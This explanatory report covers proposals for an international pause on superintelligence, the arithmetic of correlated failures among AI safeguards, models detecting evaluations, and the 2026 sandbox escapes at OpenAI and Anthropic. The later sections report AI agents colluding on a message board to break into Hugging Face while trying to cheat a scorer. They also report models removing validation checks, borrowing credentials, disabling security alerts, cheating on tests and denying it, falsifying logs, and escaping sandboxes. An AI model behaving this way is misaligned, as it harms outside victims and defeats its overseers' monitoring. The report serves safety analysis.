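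Scher and colleagues reject milder plans for related reasons. If the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused without making others comply, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Better defences would help against some attacks, but probably not against every new weapon that a superintelligence could invent. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. Some AI companies hope to use AI to speed up safety research, but Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble because the AI systems doing the work might be untrustworthy.

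Even this draft accepts some risk to make agreement more likely. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would force a violator to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding, which would make verification much easier. Scher and colleagues leave the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and they call their plan an attempt to balance benefits and drawbacks. They also propose starting with measures that build trust and transparency, because they accept that no government is ready for the full treaty. They disagree with supporters of the 80/20 approach about where these steps must end and how much danger remains if governments stop halfway.

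### Objections to the strict terms

Many governments would probably refuse these terms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that countries that import chips will resist controls that give the United States and a few other chip-producing countries power over their computing. It also warns that officials could abuse a registry of chips and that large AI companies could use the rules to keep out competitors. The scholar Milton Mueller argues that controlling AI computation would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race is the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, but this argument persuades only those who think superintelligence is likely soon.

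According to *How to Catch a GPU*, finding hidden sites is the first part of a treaty to fail as limits become stricter, and satellites have no realistic chance of finding 17 chips in an office. Inspectors would certainly miss some violations of the 16-chip cap. These violations matter little while small sites need many years to do anything dangerous, but the cap therefore depends on the research ban, which is probably even harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think agencies could find large data centres within days or weeks. They expect verification devices for existing chips to take one to two years, and the ideal tools two to five.

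Enforcement may be the most dangerous part. The draft allows countries to disrupt a project if sanctions fail, and a nuclear-armed state might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Mistakes are also likely. A detection method that wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary data centres would produce 100 false suspects. Ifft recalls the trouble caused by "Curveball", an unreliable informant, over Iraq in 2003, and how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, even though inspectors had unlimited access. If an agreement treated every violation as a threat to human survival, governments would be under pressure to act on similarly unreliable evidence.

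A looser agreement reduces that pressure but allows more dangerous models to exist legally. It also lets a violator start closer to the danger threshold. Suppose a model becomes uncontrollable when trained with 10²⁷ operations. A country that may legally use up to 10²⁶ needs only ten times its limit to get there, whereas one restricted to 10²⁴ needs a thousand times its limit and has less experience with large models. Strict limits are harder to agree on and police, but they give other countries longer to notice serious cheating.

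To make limits easier to accept, Finke suggests that countries agree to a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, a period based on how quickly an outsider could build a competing data centre. The withdrawal option would protect a country that stopped trusting the agreement, but it would also give any country that changed its mind a legal way out. Finke examined eight sets of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified exactly when its restrictions should end.

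### Where governments stand in late 2026

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a direct channel for discussing AI incidents, but they did not agree to any limits. The next round of talks was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". According to the news site Arab48 (2026), the White House document did not explain how the channel would work, who would run it, or which incidents would count.

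Before the summit, Trump said he opposed new rules that could slow AI development, but that the authorities could intervene if necessary. China emphasised the need to keep advanced systems under human control, which does not commit it to slowing down. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) still advised against ruling out a slowdown. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has since made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that MIRI's treaty would require him to give up that lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, and that the summit's limited results may be nearly all the relationship allows.

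The incident channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and California's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody.

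McGuire thinks the talks could help both countries understand the risks and build confidence, and MIRI's staged plan begins the same way. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the United States could also start by testing chip inspections and location checks on the exports it already controls, then use what it learns in a wider agreement. Both steps are much easier to adopt than a limit on training because neither requires anyone to slow down. Work on building meters into chips, however, cannot wait for a treaty. If development began at the start of 2027, the meters would not be in wide use until between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Any agreement before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, sales records, informants and spies.

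## What several imperfect safeguards add up to

A treaty that relied on inspectors, sales records, informants and spies would use several weak checks in the hope that no violator could get past them all. This is defence in depth, which engineers use in almost every industry where an accident could kill many people. A nuclear power plant, for example, has reliable equipment for normal operation, instruments to detect problems, and emergency plans in case everything else fails. Among AI developers, Google DeepMind applies defence in depth to misuse and OpenAI calls it a core principle, according to Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025).

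The best-known image of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. This suits the 80/20 approach, because no single safeguard has to be perfect. The protection that the safeguards give together depends on how often they fail in the same conditions.

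### How shared failures change the arithmetic

Suppose a company has three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, together they let through 0.1% of dangerous requests (0.1³). But suppose a fifth of each safeguard's failures have the same cause, such as a disguise that fools all three. Then 2% of dangerous requests get through for that reason, however many safeguards there are. Each safeguard independently misses another 8%, so the three together let through about 2.05% (0.02 + 0.08³), roughly twenty times as much as if all their failures were independent.

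The table also assumes that each safeguard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others.

| Number of safeguards | Dangerous requests missed, independent failures | Dangerous requests missed, a fifth of failures shared | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 7.8% |

When the safeguards share a cause of failure, adding a fourth stops almost no more harmful requests and still blocks nearly 2% more of the harmless ones. The company would do much better to work on the shared cause. If it halved the shared failures from 2% to 1% and each safeguard still missed 10% overall, three safeguards would let through about 1.07% (0.01 + 0.09³) of harmful requests. Without that change, the rate would stay above 2% however many safeguards the company added.

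A company might also do better with a less accurate safeguard that fails for different reasons. Two safeguards from the table together let through 2.64% of dangerous requests. If the company replaced one of them with a safeguard that missed 20% of dangerous requests, but independently of the other, the pair would let through 2%.

Safeguards can fail together without a single common cause, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each misses 10% on average, so one might expect both to miss 1%. In fact both miss 1.81%, the average of 0.01² and 0.19². Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general rule for an AI system that makes software and another that checks it:

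*P*(flaw escapes) = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance, 0.81% in the example, measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from case to case. Ghanem suggests estimating it by comparing how often the checker misses the first system's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. If it misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, flaws escape three times as often as they would if the two systems were independent.

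A company that ignores all this and multiplies its safeguards' failure rates together will overestimate its protection. It may think its three safeguards miss one dangerous request in a thousand when they miss one in fifty, and so see no reason to pay for a better safeguard. The existing measures would then be crowding out a better one within the company, and outsiders would find this hard to notice.

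### Seven techniques with many of the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai examined whether alignment techniques, which are ways of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, tend to fail under the same conditions. They chose seven:

- **Human feedback**: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely.
- **AI feedback**: another AI system does the rating, following rules that people wrote.
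- **Weak-to-strong generalisation**: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may end up performing better than its supervisor.
- **Debate**: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI**: a proposed kind of system that would explain things and answer questions but pursue no goals.
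- **Iterated amplification**: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, uses the results to train better systems, and repeats the process.

They then judged whether each technique had a non-negligible chance of failing in each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
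|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept much cost or lost performance for safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models start feigning good behaviour early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
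| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave generally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add to the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Human feedback could fail in five of the seven conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation could fail in the same five, and also if AI systems collude. If a company already uses human feedback, adding either of them would therefore cover no new condition, although it might make failure less likely within a condition.

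This complicates the 80/20 approach, which favours measures that are easy to implement. These three techniques are easy to implement largely because they all fit into the same training process and rely on someone being able to judge a model's output, and they share weaknesses for much the same reasons. A developer that picks the easiest techniques one at a time could end up with several versions of the same safeguard.

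In the table, debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, the last. Human feedback and representation engineering share two, early deception and unsafe generalisation. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to require few resources, so adding one undemanding technique of a different kind could provide more coverage than adding two more of the usual kind. Dung and Mai warn, however, that editing a model's internal patterns during training might teach it to deceive more effectively.

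Scientist AI and iterated amplification do well in the table because they differ most from current practice, which is also why they are expensive. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for them and suggest publicly funded projects instead. They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely.

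Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. They cover only some techniques and conditions, and leave out monitoring, safety tests and government controls. They base their judgements on argument and published research rather than a new experiment, and a few of the judgements are shaky. In the text, they say iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they mark it as prone to neither. They also describe very high or sudden capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but mark this as unclear in the table. Nobody has yet trained a leading model with either debate or iterated amplification, and the techniques may not all work together.

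Counting the entries also treats every condition as equally likely and equally serious, though they surely are not. The table is best used to find overlaps worth testing, and at least one has already been tested. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model that misbehaved whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against hostile prompts could all fail together to remove this behaviour.

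### How often programs and models fail together

Software engineers have known about this difficulty since the 1980s. Some had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers from two universities, who worked from one specification without communicating. Each program had to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

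In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, which produced 48 programs good enough to test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. When they needed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. Changing the tool, the model or the language did not eliminate the shared failures.

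Voting still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three, which fails when at least two of its members do, failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for a group of three would have been below one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419, because the other members outvoted the worst program's unusual mistakes. Voting could not correct a mistake that most of a group had made.

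Ron and colleagues describe this as strong evidence that the method is useful, and it is for ordinary software, where crashing a third as often makes a product better. For a safeguard against catastrophe, the gap between 131 and less than one matters more, because anyone who assumed independence would have been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

AI models also tend to give the same wrong answers to exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built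 them.

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Buying the checker from a different company may not solve the problem because, as Ghanem points out, entirely separate companies can still train their models on much of the same public text and code.

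These percentages measure how similar two models' errors are, but not how often both models fail on the same question. Two models that rarely fail on the same question could still choose the same wrong answer whenever they do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases where at least one is wrong. This is closer to what a safeguard designer needs to know. Results on exam questions are also only a rough guide to how well models would spot dangerous behaviour, where the correct answer may be much less clear.

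The rule for combining the models' answers also makes a large difference. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A system that stopped for human review whenever any model disagreed would therefore have caught many of the majority's errors. It would also have stopped on many questions that the majority had answered correctly, and those extra reviews would cost money.

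### When extra guards make things worse

Adding a safeguard can also weaken the ones already there. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the danger and described three ways it might happen.

One problem is common-mode error, Sagan's term for common-cause failure. Each new guard might secretly work for the attackers, and a single insider could defeat the whole force. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives a mechanical example. A DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines so that it could survive losing one, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, so one accident destroyed them all. The shared geometrical mistake in the experiment by Ron and colleagues is a documented AI case.

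Another problem is shirking, where people check less carefully because they expect others to check too. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that nobody noticed partly because there were so many reviewers. There seems to be no documented case of this with AI safeguards. The nearest evidence is a controlled study that Ghanem cites, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. That shows misplaced confidence in a tool, but not that people checked less because they expected somebody else to check.

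A company could easily test whether reviewers shirk by planting the same flaws in two sets of work, telling reviewers that an AI system had already checked one set, and comparing how many flaws they found in each.

Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, or taking more risks because the system seems safer. Norman's example is drivers who go faster when they wear seat belts. Nobody has clearly documented this for AI either, but Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 behind a blunt filter, instead of waiting for a better one, is somewhat similar. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, the company still relies on extra safeguards to offer Fable 5.1 to everyone, and limits Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, to vetted customers.

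Mowshowitz's review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argued that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was the company's weaker Opus model. On that view, the safeguards backfire only if a stronger model with more safeguards is riskier than a weaker one with fewer, and there is no good evidence either way.

Norman adds a fourth problem, that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in their way. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. OpenAI's audits found similar behavior in AI models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models had removed validation checks that blocked their progress, or used other people's credentials to finish a task. In another case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it took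 the instruction to cover them too.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's ideas with a computer simulation of a simple security system. The results supported two of them. With common-mode error, adding guards made the system less secure. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system vulnerable to serious harm from a common-mode error. If AI works the same way, a company that releases more powerful models because it trusts its safeguards may do well for a long time, then suffer badly from one trick that defeats all the safeguards.

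In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan had shown a need for careful planning, not that extra guards were useless. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed only the assumption about additional guards. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards are otherwise independent.

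| Effect of each additional guard on everyone's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% |
| Reduces it by 15% of its current level | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Reduces it by 5% of its current level | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

Nobody knew which curve was right, and Bunn thought it probably differed between sites. More guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight, and it could require two people to be present for every critical task, which would hinder an insider. A single traitor who would be disastrous in a force of five may not matter much in a force of twenty.

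The weakness of the "more is worse" argument is therefore that it depends on numbers that somebody could measure. Bunn recommended measuring them with mock attacks. He also objected to rating a guard force without saying whom it has to stop, since a force that can beat three attackers may be helpless against ten. American regulators specify the attack that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, which means deciding how much risk from larger attacks the public should accept. AI developers could likewise state which attackers, with what resources, their combined safeguards are meant to stop, and test all the layers together against that standard.

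### Models that recognise a test

Bunn noted that mock attacks are flawed because the guards always know they are in an exercise. AI models, too, increasingly detect when they are being tested, and this may be the most important weakness that current AI safeguards share. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three ways of overseeing AI: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three become less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being watched.

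AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the accompanying technical report that some are weakening faster than they expected. One AI model now commonly monitors another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives some of the figures. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes; the previous limit was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was present.

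AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. The testers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI system can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Refusal and monitoring together therefore stopped about 84% of the runs (1 − 0.36 × 0.45). The two safeguards did better together than either did alone, but the monitor missed a much larger share of escapes than it had with older models. It still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

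Checks on the same model can also fail together for ordinary reasons. Earlier in 2026, AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted cheating less than half the time when asked. Reading their reasoning did not reveal all the cheating either, because some models wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated. Questioning a model and reading its reasoning both depend on what it discloses, so the two checks are less independent than they look.

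A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. According to Infobae, two OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real cases. Their guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. Models that guessed correctly succeeded 61% of the time, while those that thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions succeeded 23% of the time.

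Other experiments found the effect that safety researchers usually fear. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, training cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine alignment* reports that the training also made the model more likely to mention that it might be in a test. Removing such thoughts from the model's reasoning increased misbehaviour, and adding them reduced it, so part of the improvement may have been limited to tests.

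More recently, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Developers cannot yet correct for the effect of evaluation awareness on test results. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its suspicion of being tested to a choice it made. The company says little about whether the suspicion made those choices better or worse, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Readers therefore know that the results are unreliable, but not whether they make the model look better or worse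 than it is.

Several safeguards can add much less protection when the same models evade all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer tests it, has it audited and monitors its use. Each check misses 20% of dangerous models, and harmless models always pass. If the checks are independent, three clean results reduce the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.09%. Now suppose that 30% of dangerous models recognise all three checks and behave well during them, while each check independently misses 20% of the rest. Three clean results then reduce the chance only to about 3.3%, and a fourth check that the same models also recognise would lower it to about 3.2%.

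OpenAI's answer is to combine fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI auditors that search hard for failures. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that the company thinks the three together give stronger evidence than any one alone. That is probably right, since models seem to suspect they are being tested much less often during real work. But all three rely on observing a model's behaviour, and real work offers few chances to cause a catastrophe, so a model that misbehaved only when the stakes were high could pass them all.

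Safeguards that do not depend on what the model suspects would add more protection. A model without a password cannot use it, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Ghanem recommends software analysers that apply fixed rules, as well as mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. These methods do not share an AI checker's blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover, but a program that correctly implements a bad specification will still pass. A human reviewer can also be independent, but less so after reading the AI system's verdict.

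Some of these safeguards are cheap, but restricting an agent's permissions and removing its internet access reduce the work it can do for paying customers. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer adding another monitor, even when limiting the agent's access would protect them from more risks.

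## The 2026 escapes from test environments

Limiting what an AI agent can reach protects the public only if the limit holds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their limits had failed during tests of their models' hacking ability, and that the models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Both companies had deliberately run these tests without some of the safeguards used in their products, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how good a model is at it. Containing the models therefore depended mainly on the sandbox.

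OpenAI's sandbox was a partial measure. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared service that fetched packages from the internet for them. OpenAI's technical report (2026) on the incident describes such arrangements as a balance between security and usefulness, based on the threat as the company then understood it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026) found that by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.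 About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among these. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their results.

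The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Other agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the package service, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests two days later. The people leading the response did not yet understand that agents were cooperating, and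 by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and did not examine the earlier warnings, so this part of the account comes from the company itself. OpenAI had little reason to invent it, because it is embarrassing to the company.

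### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases the company found within days. The company found a fourth in August and disclosed it in September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

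- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It did this in four separate runs. In all four it recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry's own security systems removed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
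- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had also failed to notice, and the January case went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

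The table compares what happened to each safeguard at the two companies.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got around it | Missing because of a misconfiguration |
| Isolation of agents from each other | Agents got around it | Not tested, since each run used a single agent |
| Filters used in products | Off for the test | Off for the test |
| The models' own restraint | Of 533 agents on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined in | One model stopped by itself when it recognised a real target |
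| Monitoring | Security alerts worked, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running | Mostly checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| Human response | Staff let one test continue and restarted others after repairs | None until the July search |

### One mistake behind several failures

At OpenAI, the two safeguards meant to keep agents apart from each other and off the internet both depended on the same package service, and both failed through it.

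The message board then removed a third kind of independence, between separate test runs. Suppose 1,000 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one escapes is about 63%, and the average number of escapes is one. If the agents can share what they find, the chance that at least one escapes is the same, but the first to escape can let out all the others, so the average rises to about 632.

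Testing without product safeguards also removed several layers of protection at once. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. The company had also invested heavily in monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. Switching off filters that block hacking makes sense when measuring a model's hacking ability, but the measurement doesn't require switching off monitors that only observe the model.

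Training probably weakened the models' restraint as well. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards by cheating during training, and that such cheating became more common as the main research model was trained further. The same habit made agents more likely to look for gaps in the sandbox and to exploit any they found. The staff who let the tests continue made a less closely related mistake, since they had seen real evidence and misjudged it.

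Monitoring relies on accurate records, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether agents altered them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. If agents could change those logs, adding more monitors that read them would achieve little.

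Anthropic's incidents have a clearer common cause. Staff wrongly believed that the test environment had no connection to the internet, and they told the models the same. They therefore saw little danger in running models without filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

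Suppose, using invented numbers, that the isolation fails in 1% of runs. In those runs, the model would attack a real system 5% of the time if it knew it was online, but 60% of the time if it thought everything was simulated. Someone who measured the two safeguards separately would expect real attacks in 0.05% of runs. The actual figure would be 0.6%, twelve times as high, because the model wrongly believes everything is simulated in exactly the runs where its restraint is needed.

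It is less certain how much the false assurance weakened the real models' restraint. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test setup and said the models had arguably been reasonable to think the targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as the signs of a real system became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to identify the system as real. Something in that context had biased the model, but it included both Anthropic's assurance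 and many hours of work on the task, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

The false assurance probably weakened restraint that was already poor, at least in Mythos 5. In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a test, and it still took unauthorised actions. In later simulations by Anthropic, Mythos 5 was the most prone of the models tested to act against parties outside the exercise or leave its sandbox.

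The same belief could have caused a third safeguard to fail. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled it too. Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. Fable 5's hacking filters would also have blocked the three main incidents.

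### The repairs, and a second escape

OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven the attack and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments. It also extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

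On 20 September another research model got onto the internet through a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. This time the monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Either the 30-minute rule did not cover this alert or nobody followed it.

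OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it told teams of its own agents to try to escape. After July it had kept a few outside connections for tasks such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access. The models now work with stored copies of web pages and simulated sites.

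This was the stronger measure that OpenAI had earlier avoided. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that one company acting alone would gain enough safety from disconnecting its data centres to justify the burden. He thought it would practically mean moving research teams into the buildings, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. OpenAI reduced this burden by keeping models off the internet without cutting off its researchers. The failure of the partial measure seems to have made the stronger one acceptable, but only after two escapes.

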